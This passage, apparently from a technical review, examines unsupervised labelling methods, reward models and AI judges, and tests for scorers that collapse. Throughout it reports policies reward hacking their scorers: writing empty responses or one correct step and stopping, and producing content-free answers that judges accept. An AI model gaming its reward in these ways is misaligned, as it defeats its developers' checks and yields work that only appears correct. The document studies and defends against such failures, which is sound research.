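| Checking grade-school mathematics | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca preferences | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Predicting an author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% | not tested |

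On Alpaca, the human labels that ICM was compared against came from one annotator per example, while the test labels were the majority vote of four. ICM's lead there shows only that it can beat noisy human labels. Models given randomly corrupted labels of the same accuracy did worse, so random errors can't explain ICM's results.

In a larger test, Wen and colleagues used 5,000 ICM-labelled pairs to train a reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet, then used that reward model to train an assistant. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. A Claude 4 Opus reward model gave these scores, so they do not directly measure what people prefer.

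ICM can recover only concepts that are already salient in the pretrained model. Wen and colleagues built a set of poem pairs in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM labelled them no better than chance. ICM also cannot distinguish a coherent labelling that follows the intended concept from one that follows a different concept, so it shares part of the problem that Farquhar and colleagues found in CCS.

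### Unsupervised process reward models

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) trains a scorer, uPRM, on a similar kind of coherence. uPRM learns to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution without using step labels or final answers.

The training signal comes from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general language model. To score a proposed set of labels, Gadetsky and colleagues place a plus sign after each step labelled correct and a minus sign after the first step labelled wrong. They then add up the log probabilities that the language model assigns to these signs.

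For example, suppose the language model is given the corrupted solution "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 58, 340 + 58 = 398" and assigns a plus sign a probability of 0.95 after the first step, 0.2 after the second and 0.9 after the third. The four possible proposals then score as follows.

| First wrong step | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| Step 2 | 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 | −0.27 |
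| Step 3 | 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.019 | −3.96 |
| None | 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.171 | −1.77 |

Language models often judge better when they see several cases together, so Gadetsky and colleagues join about 13 solutions, each with its proposed signs, into one long text and average the scores. The model reads each solution after the earlier ones and their signs.

#### Two degenerate labellings

Joint scoring brings back the degenerate solution seen with ICM, because the language model learns to continue any pattern in the signs. In preliminary experiments, the score favoured two useless labellings, one that marked the first step of every solution as wrong and one that marked no steps as wrong.

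Suppose the labelling marks the first step as wrong in all 13 solutions. The language model might give the minus sign a probability of 0.1 in the first solution, 0.5 in the second and, once it has picked up the pattern, 0.99 in the other 11. The average score is then −0.24. If correct labels average −0.27 per solution, as in the example above, the useless labelling scores higher.

Gadetsky and colleagues subtract a penalty when too many predictions fall into these two "corner" categories. A solution with T steps has the weight

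W = 1 + ln √(T + 1),

so longer solutions count for slightly more. The penalty is the total weight of the corner predictions minus 75% of the total weight of the batch, or zero if that is negative. With 13 solutions of six steps each, nine corner predictions incur no penalty. If all 13 are corner predictions, the average score falls by 0.49, which takes the useless labelling from −0.24 to −0.73.

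This restriction is weaker than ICM's logical rules. It covers only the two labellings that Gadetsky and colleagues observed, so a judge could mark the second step as wrong in every solution without penalty. It can also penalise accurate labels, since a batch of easy problems might contain mostly correct solutions.

Models trained with different thresholds did not differ significantly in performance, so the exact threshold matters little. Another part of the method may prevent most of the collapse.

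#### The entropy term

That other part could be the entropy term. uPRM assigns a probability to each possible error position, and training adds γ times the entropy of these probabilities to the objective. Entropy is highest when all positions are equally likely, so the term discourages the model from becoming certain too early.

Gadetsky and colleagues tried three values of γ:

- With γ = 1, the entropy fell almost to zero by step 400. This run reached the highest joint score, but they warn that such a model may be exploiting flaws in the score.
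- With γ = 3, the entropy fell gradually. They used this value for their main results.
- With γ = 9, the predictions stayed almost uniform, so the model learned little from the score.

The result for γ = 1 suggests that the solutions strongly influence one another. If the language model scored each solution separately, the best uPRM at γ = 1 would reproduce the probabilities in the table above, with 0.76 on the second step. The near-zero entropy means either that the language model is almost certain about most solutions or, more plausibly, that joint scoring rewards labels that reinforce each other.

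An entropy term can't replace a safeguard against constant verdicts, because a model can maximise entropy by giving every position the same probability in every solution. Setting the term's weight, γ, too high therefore produces a different useless scorer, one with uniform probabilities. Developers can choose γ without labels by checking whether the entropy collapses, as Gadetsky and colleagues did.

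#### Finding errors and selecting answers

ProcessBench, which tests whether a judge can find the first wrong step in a solution, is well suited to detecting collapse because its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones. Both degenerate labellings would score 0, since always answering "no error" gets every flawed solution wrong and always answering "first step wrong" gets every correct solution wrong. The baseline in the next table is the same language model scoring each solution separately. All figures are percentages.

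| Data set | Baseline F1 | uPRM F1 | uPRM on flawed solutions | uPRM on correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.8 | 58.3 | 44 | 89 |
| MATH | 42.8 | 52.6 | 41 | 72 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.4 | 42.7 | 35 | 55 |
| Omni-MATH | 26.6 | 39.8 | 34 | 48 |

uPRM clearly hasn't collapsed, and it improves on the baseline everywhere. But it still finds the first error in fewer than half of the flawed solutions, and Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that it may lag behind the best supervised models on this test.

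When used to choose the best of eight answers, uPRM reached an average accuracy of 60.1% on three mathematics benchmarks. Nine supervised process reward models reached between 60.0% and 60.8%, so this test barely distinguishes the models. The results with Llama-3.2-1B, a small policy, are more informative. Its average accuracy rose from 14.6% with one answer to 31.7% when uPRM guided a search with 256 candidates. The guided search beat choosing the most common answer by up to 6.9 points. For larger policies, choosing the most common answer was already a strong method.

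#### Reinforcement learning with uPRM

Gadetsky and colleagues then used uPRM as the reward for training three policies. They compared it with a final-answer checker and with a supervised version, sPRM, which used the same architecture and training solutions but learned from human step labels. The table gives average accuracy on the three benchmarks.

| Policy | Answer checker | sPRM | uPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
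| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | collapsed too early to test | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | collapsed too early to test | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 45.8% | 47.3% |

The uPRM policies did slightly better than those trained with the checker, and both Math policies completed training without signs of reward hacking. The Qwen2.5-7B policy eventually exploited uPRM, so its result comes from the last checkpoint saved before that happened. The sPRM result for the 1.5B policy also comes from the last checkpoint saved before reward hacking.

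Policies trained with the sPRM reward model learned to write empty or nearly empty responses, which sPRM rewarded. With the uPRM reward model, the Qwen2.5-7B policy learned after about 100 training steps to write one correct opening step and stop. The reward approximates the lowest score of any step, so writing another step could lower it.

To find the cause, Gadetsky and colleagues used ordinary supervised learning to train another reward model on labels generated by uPRM. A policy trained with this model still exploited the reward by putting its whole solution into one long step, but it did not produce empty responses. The difference therefore seems to come mainly from the labels rather than the training procedure, though it isn't clear which property of the labels matters.

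### When the written reasoning collapses

A judge's verdicts can stay accurate for a while as its written reasoning breaks down. The reward depends only on the verdict, so training reinforces every token of a response that ends in the correct verdict, including any nonsense. Hong and colleagues add that this kind of training tends to reduce the entropy of the judge's writing, which narrows the range of criteria it considers.

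Yang and colleagues had labels for ProofVerifier, but most came from other language models. They kept a generated proof only if all five verdicts from three models agreed. People then checked samples from each group of proofs, and the researchers discarded 12 of the 30 groups for low agreement. In the remaining groups, the labels matched human judgement 94.3% of the time on average.

#### Length and the bias towards acceptance

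At the start of training, the judges tended to accept proofs, and their acceptances were much shorter than their rejections, which had to explain an error. The way reinforcement learning weights tokens can amplify this. Suppose one response has 200 tokens and another has 2,000. Standard GRPO gives each response the same total weight, so each token of the short one counts ten times as much. A common alternative, DAPO, weights all tokens equally, so the long response gets 91% of the total weight.

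In the experiments, GRPO weighting led to almost empty reasoning, even though the reward still looked normal. DAPO weighting led to very long, repetitive reasoning. Yang and colleagues combined the two, with 60% of the weight from GRPO and 40% from DAPO. In the example, the short response would get 34% of the total weight and the long one 66%. The combined weighting kept the reasoning length stable at all three model sizes they trained.

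#### Early signs and a fluency check

Before a collapse, the judge began to repeat phrases, interrupt itself or give verdicts without support. In one example, it repeatedly debated whether to print "True" or "False", then correctly rejected the proof. A reward based only on the verdict counts this response as a success. In the collapses that Yang and colleagues inspected, the judge often degraded severely within 5 to 10 training steps of the first such responses.

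A second language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, therefore checks the writing for repetition, loops, irrelevant insertions and unsupported conclusions, but doesn't assess the mathematics. If it finds a problem, the response is treated as invalid when the reward is calculated, whatever verdict the response gives.

In one sampled period, the fluency check flagged between 0.6% and 2.0% of responses. Yang and colleagues report true positive and true negative rates of about 96%. A 96% true negative rate usually means that a check wrongly flags 4% of good responses, but this check would then have flagged more than 2% of all responses. The figures therefore probably mean that about 96% of flagged responses were bad and about 96% of unflagged responses were good. If so, about 4% of unflagged responses were bad, and the check missed more bad responses than it caught, though it may have caught the worst ones.

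With the fluency check and the new weighting, training stayed stable for more than 300 steps. The check added about 20% to the training time and cost roughly $200 for the main run. Because the stable run used both changes, it doesn't show how much the check contributed on its own.

On 238 proofs with human labels, training raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 71.6% to 76.8% and the 32-billion-parameter judge's from 72.5% to 82.4%. Accepting every proof would score 59%. Training also reduced the smaller judge's bias towards acceptance. It accepted about 43% of the incorrect proofs, down from 56%, while its accuracy on correct proofs stayed at about 90%.

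## Testing a trained scorer for collapse

A useless scorer can have low loss or high accuracy, so developers need tests that such a scorer fails. The tests need held-out prompts, each with several outputs, some correct and some wrong, preferably sampled from the policy the scorer will judge. The table lists six checks in the order a developer might run them.

| Check | What it detects | Bad result |
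|---|---|---|
| Compare with the best constant scorer | A scorer that has learned only the base rate | Results no better than the constant's |
| Measure the spread of scores within and between prompts | A scorer that is constant within each prompt | Nearly all the spread lies between prompts |
| Pair outputs with the wrong prompt | A scorer that ignores the prompt | A borrowed answer scores as high as the right one |
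| Score empty and off-topic outputs | Errors in unseen regions | Any of them outscores a correct answer |
| Swap the order of two answers | A judge that picks by position | The verdict changes with the order |
| Report accuracy separately on correct and incorrect outputs | A judge that nearly always gives one verdict | One figure near 100%, the other near 0% |

### Comparing with the best constant

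The best constant prediction depends on the metric. For accuracy it is the most common label, for squared error the mean label, and for absolute error the median label. For cross-entropy it is the base rate. If 90% of outputs are correct, always predicting 0.9 gives a loss of 0.325 nats, so a scorer with a held-out loss of 0.32 nats is barely better than a constant.

Liang and colleagues included such a baseline when they tested 27 robot evaluators. Their test has 17,381 one-second steps in which a robot gained or lost progress. Only 1,702 of these are losses, so always predicting a gain is right about 90% of the time. The best evaluator was right only 86.5% of the time.

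They also report Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for gains and losses. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For losses, precision is the share of predicted losses that are real, and recall is the share of real losses that the evaluator detects. An evaluator that always predicts a gain gets a Macro-F1 of about 0.47, which is higher than half of the specialised single-camera evaluators.

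An evaluator can do worse than the constant without having collapsed. Most of these evaluators predicted a loss of progress too often, which is the opposite fault. The median specialised evaluator predicted a loss on a quarter of the steps where the robot was making progress.

### Spread within and between prompts

Suppose a scorer gives four answers to an easy sum 0.90, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.91, and four answers to a hard proof 0.30, 0.31, 0.30 and 0.31. The standard deviation is 0.30 across all eight scores but 0.005 within each prompt, so differences between answers to the same prompt account for only 0.03% of the total variance. A test that checked only the overall standard deviation would miss this.

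Accuracy measures that pool all the prompts can hide this too. In the earlier case, half the prompts are easy, with 90% of answers correct, and half are hard, with 10% correct. A scorer that uses only the prompt has a pooled AUC of 0.90, because a random correct answer usually comes from an easy prompt and a random wrong one from a hard prompt. Within each prompt, its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing. Developers should therefore compute AUC for each prompt and then average the results.

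A good scorer should produce a small spread when every sampled answer to a prompt is correct, so this check needs prompts with known mistakes among their answers. For reward models trained on pairs, the spread between prompts has no meaning, because adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the loss. The developer can instead compare the spread within a prompt with the typical gap between right and wrong answers.

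### Outputs under the wrong prompt

A developer can check whether a scorer uses the prompt by taking two prompts, each with its own answer, and scoring both answers under each prompt. The table gives invented scores for a reward model.

| Answer | Under "17 × 24" | Under "20 × 20" |
|---|---|---|
| "408" | 3 | −6 |
| "400" | 1 | −4 |

The matched scores add up to 3 − 4 = −1 and the mismatched ones to 1 − 6 = −5, a difference of 4. If each score were just the sum of one number for the prompt and one for the answer, the difference would be exactly 0, however much the scores varied. The constant that pairwise training leaves undetermined for each prompt also cancels. Over many pairs of prompts, the result is bad if the average difference is near 0 or if only about half the differences are positive. The prompts in each pair should be similar, because mismatches between unrelated prompts mostly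 test whether the answer is on topic.

In a related test, Liang and colleagues kept the video the same and narrowed the instruction. In 322 comparisons, the robot had finished the narrower task but not the full one, so the video should have scored higher under the narrower instruction. It did in 68 to 90% of cases with general-purpose models that scored whole videos, but in only 29 to 38% with four versions of Robo-Dopamine. Another model, LRM-8B, gave the video the same score under both instructions in 47% of cases. A scorer that ignores the instruction would do this every time.

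### Empty and off-topic outputs

Useful probes include an empty output, a single word, the prompt copied back, a fluent essay on another topic, and a correct first step with nothing after it. In experiments by Gadetsky and colleagues, policies learned to exploit both nearly empty responses and lone first steps. The developer should check the highest probe score instead of the average, because optimisation favours whatever scores highest. Passing is only weak evidence of safety. If 100 varied probes produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, since a scorer with that rate would pass all 100 about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

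In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer of written reasoning and tested it against wordy filler with no mathematical content. The filler averaged 235 words, compared with 50 for the good reasoning. The scorer gave the good reasoning a higher score in 99.3% of 292 comparisons, so it had not learned to reward length. But its training negatives included the same kind of filler, so the result doesn't show how it would score an unfamiliar kind.

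A flat score is a fault only when the input contains enough information to judge. Liang and colleagues tested seven general-purpose models on 22 videos in which the camera showed nothing relevant to the task. When the models had to compare neighbouring frames, with no option to abstain, six reported a gain on 55 to 99% of the steps. When the models scored whole videos instead, their scores stayed almost constant, which is a sensible response to such videos.

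### Swapping the order of answers

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers in both orders. It picks the better answer both times for 55 pairs, the worse answer both times for 10, and whichever answer comes first for the other 35. Its accuracy across the 200 comparisons is (110 + 35)/200 = 72.5%, but it is right in both orders for only 55% of pairs. If the developer had tested only one order, with the better answer usually first, the accuracy could have been as high as 90%.

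A judge that samples its reasoning may also give different verdicts on identical input, so the developer should rerun the judge with the order unchanged as a control. Liang and colleagues used this control to test seven evaluators that process several camera views together. Changing which camera came first reduced agreement with the original predictions by 10 to 49 percentage points more than a rerun did. The test used only 18 clips, but the effect appeared in all seven.

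### Correct and incorrect outputs separately

The next table shows four judges on a dataset where 90% of the outputs are correct. Balanced accuracy is the ordinary average of the accuracies on correct and incorrect outputs. The last column is the harmonic mean of the same two accuracies, which ProcessBench uses as its F1.

| Judge | Accuracy | On correct outputs | On incorrect outputs | Balanced accuracy | Harmonic mean |
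|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "correct" | 90% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Says "correct" at random, 90% of the time | 82% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 18% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Useful judge | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Plain accuracy ranks the constant judge first. Balanced accuracy gives all three useless judges 50%, and the harmonic mean also separates the constant judge from the coin-flip judge. ProcessBench requires a judge to identify the first wrong step in a flawed solution, so guessing scores lower there than in the table.

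A harmonic mean of 60% could come from accuracies of 60% on both kinds of output, or 90% on one and 45% on the other, so developers should report both accuracies next to it.

### A metric that gives a clock full marks

Robotics papers often report *value-order correlation*, the correlation between a model's scores and elapsed time, averaged over successful videos. Progress and time rise together in these videos, so a good progress scorer should do well, but a clock that only counts frames does perfectly. Liang and colleagues included such a clock as a control. Its value-order correlation was 1.000, higher than that of any real evaluator, while its F1 score for detecting losses of progress was 0.

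A nearly constant scorer can also do well on this metric, because correlation does not depend on the size of the differences between scores. Scores of 0.980, 0.981, 0.982 and 0.983 on evenly spaced frames have a correlation of 1 with time. If the score is exactly constant, the correlation is undefined (0 divided by 0), so a program that skips undefined values when averaging would leave out the videos on which the scorer had collapsed.

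The same fault appears in real models. The 4B RoboReward model had a value-order correlation of 0.81 but an F1 of only 0.07 on losses. An early version of Robo-Dopamine had a lower correlation, 0.32, but a higher F1, 0.20. Liang and colleagues also looked at videos in which the robot lost progress or did not finish. For nearly two thirds of the evaluators, scores on most of these videos followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task.

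### Test suites built from real robot failures

A clock fails only on videos where time passes and the task doesn't advance. Such cases are scarce in ordinary recordings, so Liang and colleagues collected them in a benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K. It has 1,117 videos of learned policies running on five kinds of robot, across 52 tasks. Annotators marked when each requirement of a task was met or lost, and whether each camera showed enough to judge it. Four suites separate success from something that usually accompanies it:

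- **Motion without effect.** A robot makes a wiping motion with nothing in its gripper, or presses a switch that doesn't flip.
- **Wrong object, destination or order.** The robot grasps and places an object competently but breaks the instruction.
- **Achievement later lost.** A requirement is met and then undone, as when a robot shelves books and knocks the shelf over.
- **Hidden evidence.** One camera shows the decisive moment and another misses it.

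The researchers measured false credit on 34 failed attempts from the suites for motion without effect and broken instructions. An attempt received false credit if its final score reached the median for completed attempts at the same task. Flora-Rewarder, a specialised 27-billion-parameter model, gave false credit to 3% of the failures, Robometer to 9%, VLAC-Cut to 50%, and the related VLAC-8B to 72%.

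Wrong destinations were the hardest case for step-by-step scores. General-purpose models detected at most 35% of the losses that followed a wrong placement, and no specialised model detected more than half. The general-purpose models were much better at detecting drops, which look like setbacks. Putting a cup on the wrong plate looks like progress to a scorer that doesn't check the instruction.

Results on lost achievements varied more. The best Robo-Dopamine version detected 68% of these losses and Robometer 55%, while RoboReward detected none. All 66 losses come from seven attempts, so the percentages are rough. Hiding the decisive evidence lowered Macro-F1 for 24 of 26 evaluators, and none had a way to report insufficient evidence.

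The wording and format of the request also affect the results. Gemini 3.8 Flash had Macro-F1 scores of 0.53, 0.56 and 0.62 when asked about the same videos in three different ways. A developer should therefore run these tests with the same prompt and format that training will use.

### What a flat score does in GRPO

GRPO samples a group of outputs for one prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The results, called *advantages*, determine how strongly training favours each output. If all the scores in a group are equal, the advantages are 0 and provide no training signal.

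Nearly equal scores are worse than identical ones when their differences are noise. Scores of 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98 have a mean of 0.985 and a standard deviation of 0.005, so the advantages are −1, 1, 1 and −1. Scores of 0, 1, 1 and 0 would give the same advantages. Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this helps here only if the constant is close to 0.005 or larger.

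A single stray score has an even larger effect. If seven of eight outputs score 1.0 and the last scores 0.99, the last gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get 0.38. The advantages would be the same if that output had scored 0.

A developer can check whether small differences are noise by scoring the same outputs again after a harmless change, such as rewording the judge's instructions. If the second scores are 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.98, their correlation with the first set is 0, and training would have reinforced two outputs at random. A consistent difference of 0.01 can be a usable signal once GRPO scales it up.

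#### A constant judge next to another reward

Han and colleagues analysed a judge whose score is only part of the reward. They train a planner, a language model that writes reasoning, while a second model with fixed weights, the executor, turns the reasoning into a program or an answer. The reward is

½ × (1 if the result is correct, else 0) + ½ × s × u,

where s is the judge's score for the reasoning and u is the *uplift*, the rise in the executor's success rate compared with working without the reasoning.

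Let q be the executor's success rate with a given piece of reasoning and q₀ its rate without any. If the judge always gives the score c, the expected reward is

½(1 + c)q − ½c·q₀.

For one problem, c and q₀ are the same for every piece of reasoning, so the expected reward ranks them by their success rate q alone, and the judge adds nothing to the ranking. Suppose q₀ is 0.4 and two pieces of reasoning have success rates of 0.8 and 0.6. Their expected rewards are 0.6 and 0.4 if c = 1, and 0.5 and 0.35 if c = 0.5. In both cases, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1 and −1.

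Han and colleagues came close to this case in an ablation that replaced their trained scorer with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted with the same scoring criteria. The prompted model gave the maximum score to 573 of 600 logged samples (95.5%). The next table shows the average success rate on four sets of programming problems.

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Correctness of the result only | 52.3% |
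| With the prompted judge | 51.5% |
| With the trained scorer | 54.9% |

The judge did not improve on checking the result, as the lemma predicts, and the small drop could be chance. The trained scorer had learned from both good and deliberately flawed reasoning about the same problem, which may explain its advantage. On held-out mathematics problems, its scores averaged 0.93 for good reasoning and 0.27 for flawed reasoning.

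If the developers had added the judge's score to the reward instead of multiplying it by the uplift, a nearly constant judge could have done harm. Whenever all the results in a group were correct, the rest of the reward would be the same for each, so the judge's noise would determine every advantage.

### Whether offline accuracy predicts usefulness in training

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy at ranking pairs of outputs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that *reward variance* matters too. This is the variance of the scores over outputs that the policy produces for a prompt, and it equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two random outputs. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have perfect accuracy and almost no variance.

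Suppose a policy answers 17 × 24 with "408" half the time and "398" half the time. The correct order of the outputs in the multiplication example is A, B, C, D. The table compares two reward models.

| | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| A: "408" | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| B: "398" | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| C: off topic | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| D: empty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Pairs in the right order | 100% | 50% |
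| Reward variance for this policy | 0.000025 | 0.16 |

The accurate model gives nearly the same score to the only two outputs this policy produces, so its scores have low variance. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to this variance to the power −⅓. The two models' variances differ by a factor of 6,400, so the lower bound is about 19 times as high for the accurate model. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the model's own score. It holds because low variance makes the gradient small and keeps it from growing quickly during training.

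A second theorem shows that, in the extreme case, a perfectly accurate model can raise the true reward arbitrarily more slowly than a model that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model's accuracy can be as low as 2 divided by the number of possible outputs, which is the share of pairs that include any one output. Similarly, the less accurate model in the table ranks only the three pairs with A correctly, which is enough to raise the true reward for this policy.

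Which reward model is better depends on the policy. For a policy that writes "408" half the time and nothing the other half, the accurate model's rewards have a variance of 0.245 and the other model's have a variance of 0.09. Razin and colleagues prove this more generally, and conclude that a benchmark can't rank reward models independently of the policy they will train.

The theorems may not fully apply to real training. They assume exact gradients, and the comparison between reward models treats each output's probability as a separate parameter, which no real language model does. They also analyse the unnormalised reward, whereas GRPO normalises rewards and would scale up the consistent gap of 0.01 in the example. But normalisation can't help when the low variance comes from informative outputs being rare. If only 1% of outputs score differently from the rest, 92% of groups of eight contain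 no difference to scale up.

Razin and colleagues report that experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. In some experiments, a learned reward model with higher variance trained a better policy than the true reward did. They also cite three earlier studies in which more accurate reward models did not always produce better policies.

Accuracy still matters, because it determines whether a higher score means a better output. In the RoboReward experiments, more accurate reward models generally produced better policies. A reasonable test is therefore to sample several outputs from the actual policy for each training prompt and measure both accuracy and variance on them. Before comparing variances between reward models, the developer has to put their scores on a common scale, because multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100.

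How accurate a scorer needs to be also depends on its use. In the tests by Liang and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model, scored whole videos of attempts at tasks. The attempt it gave the highest final score was the most complete one 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. That is accurate enough for filtering data. But the model detected only 24% of the steps in which a robot lost progress, so a policy it rewarded at every step would rarely lose reward for undoing its work.

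## Keeping a scorer reliable while a policy is optimised against it

A scorer can pass every test in the previous section and still fail once a policy trains against it. Those tests use outputs the policy produces before training, and training shifts the policy towards different outputs, whose scores nobody has checked.

The small scorer s = b + w·f shows the problem. After one pairwise step on A and B, it had b = 0 and w = 0.1 and correctly ranked A, B, C and D, which all have an f between 0 and 1. Suppose the policy then produces a page of equations that never reaches an answer. The page has more of the surface marks of a worked answer than any real answer does, so its f is 3 and it scores 0.3, against 0.1 for A.

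Adding E as a negative doesn't solve this. Ranking A above B requires a positive w, because 1.0w has to exceed 0.8w. Ranking A above E requires a negative w, because 1.0w has to exceed 3w. No value of w meets both requirements, and b doesn't affect the ranking. One pairwise step on A and E moves w to −1.0. E then has the lowest score, but the empty output has the highest.

The scorer needs a second feature that distinguishes E from A. This feature, g, is 1 for outputs that give no final answer and 0 for the rest, and its weight is −0.4. The last column of the table adds g and keeps w at 0.1.

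| Output | f | Score at w = 0.1 | After a step on A and E | With the second feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "408" | 1.0 | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.10 |
| B: "398" | 0.8 | 0.08 | −0.80 | 0.08 |
| C: off topic | 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.50 | −0.35 |
| D: empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.40 |
| E: equations, no answer | 3 | 0.30 | −3.00 | −0.10 |

A large pretrained model probably has such a feature already, so training on new negatives can make the model use it, but a small scorer trained on frozen features may not have one.

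### Over-optimisation

*Over-optimisation* means raising a score so far that true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "gold" scores instead. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimised policies against those models. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

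Let d be the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The gold score followed d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning, where α describes the early gain and β the later loss. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 outputs, and the gain falls back to zero at d = 4. Larger reward models and more training data both raised the gold scores that policies reached.

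Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs leaving the reward model's training distribution, as output E does. Simple random noise in the score would reduce the gain but not reverse it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant error does no harm. It also describes other possible curves, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement.

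In some recent experiments with AI judges, the early improvement does not occur. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on grade-school mathematics with GRPO and no KL penalty. The judges read the problem and the solution but not the reference answer, and their weights stayed fixed. The table gives results for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and judges from the Qwen2.5 family. The final rates of wrong acceptance are averages over steps 101 to 150, and the final accuracies are from step 150.

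| Source of reward | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Accuracy on new problems, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B judge | 56%, 98% | 61%, 43% |
| 3B judge | 36%, 78% | 61%, 59% |
| 7B judge | 22%, 54% | 61%, 61% |
| Correct answers | no judge | 61%, 65% |

The 7B judge had an AUC of 0.87 on the policy's original outputs, which would have looked good in an offline test. By the end of optimisation, it accepted more than half of the wrong answers. One solution it accepted was correct until the last line, where the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

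The last row is a control that used the same training recipe with a correct reward. It raised accuracy by 5.4 points on a larger set of 500 problems, so the recipe could improve this policy. A policy with 0.5 billion parameters showed no clear gain even in the control, so its flat accuracy under the 7B judge is weaker evidence. Under the 1.5B judge, though, its accuracy fell from 33% to 9%.

Accuracy on the training samples was misleading. It rose in 11 of the 12 combinations of policy and judge, but in the four of these that Wang checked, the policy was mostly giving its most likely answer more consistently, and that answer had not detectably improved. To detect over-optimisation, developers should therefore also measure the accuracy of the policy's most likely answers to held-out problems.

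Within a model family, policies fooled the larger judge less. But judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families differed widely, so size alone is a poor guide. The experiment covered only 12 combinations, too few to show whether the speed of the decline depends on the judge's own ability or on how much more capable it is than the policy.

### Content-free answers and their use as negatives

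A judge that has the reference answer can fail too. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a training run in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared each of the policy's responses with a reference and answered yes or no. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the policy moved rapidly away from its starting point. It had learned to write responses that contained no solution, and the judge kept accepting them.

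To fix this, Zhao and colleagues took an existing set of 160,000 judged responses, sampled 20,000 of its examples, had GPT-4o-mini write new solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each. These fragments rarely contain part of a solution, so they labelled them all as negatives. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the combined 180,000 examples.

The next table compares it with the same base model before judge training and with a judge trained on the original 160,000 examples. The false-positive rate is the share of content-free answers that a judge accepts, across ten such answers and five test sets. VerifyBench measures accuracy on ordinary responses.

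| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst false-positive rate | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, the judge in the collapsed run | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% | 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B without judge training | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with the new negatives | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% | 84.4% |

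The 72B judge was highly accurate on ordinary responses but accepted two thirds of the empty ones, so an accuracy benchmark does not reveal this fault. Ordinary judge training removed most of the problem in the 7B model. Adding the new negatives then cut the average false-acceptance rate by another factor of about ten and the worst rate by a factor of four. The model's score fell by half a point on VerifyBench and rose by almost two points on its harder version, while its agreement with people barely changed.

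None of the ten test answers appeared among the new negatives, so the judge did not memorise them. But the test covers only very short answers without content, a small part of what a policy might discover. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) still found nonsense that strong reward models score highly.

Changing how the judge was used was less dependable than retraining it. Asking for reasoning before the verdict and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the 72B model's average false-positive rate to 50.9% but raised the untrained 7B model's to 40.4%. Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge only compared the response with the reference, cut the 72B model's rate on grade-school mathematics from 87.6% to zero. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to understand the answer.

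### The repair cycle

Repairs of this kind can become a routine:

1. Collect outputs that score high, from policy training or from a deliberate search.
2. Identify the bad ones.
3. Pair each bad output with a good answer to the same prompt, add the pairs to the training data and retrain the scorer.
4. Search again, this time against the new scorer.

Labelling the outputs is hard because the scorer being repaired can't do it, and treating every surprising high score as an error would wrongly label good but unusual answers as negatives. People can label the outputs, but this costs money. Two methods from 2025 try to avoid most of that cost.

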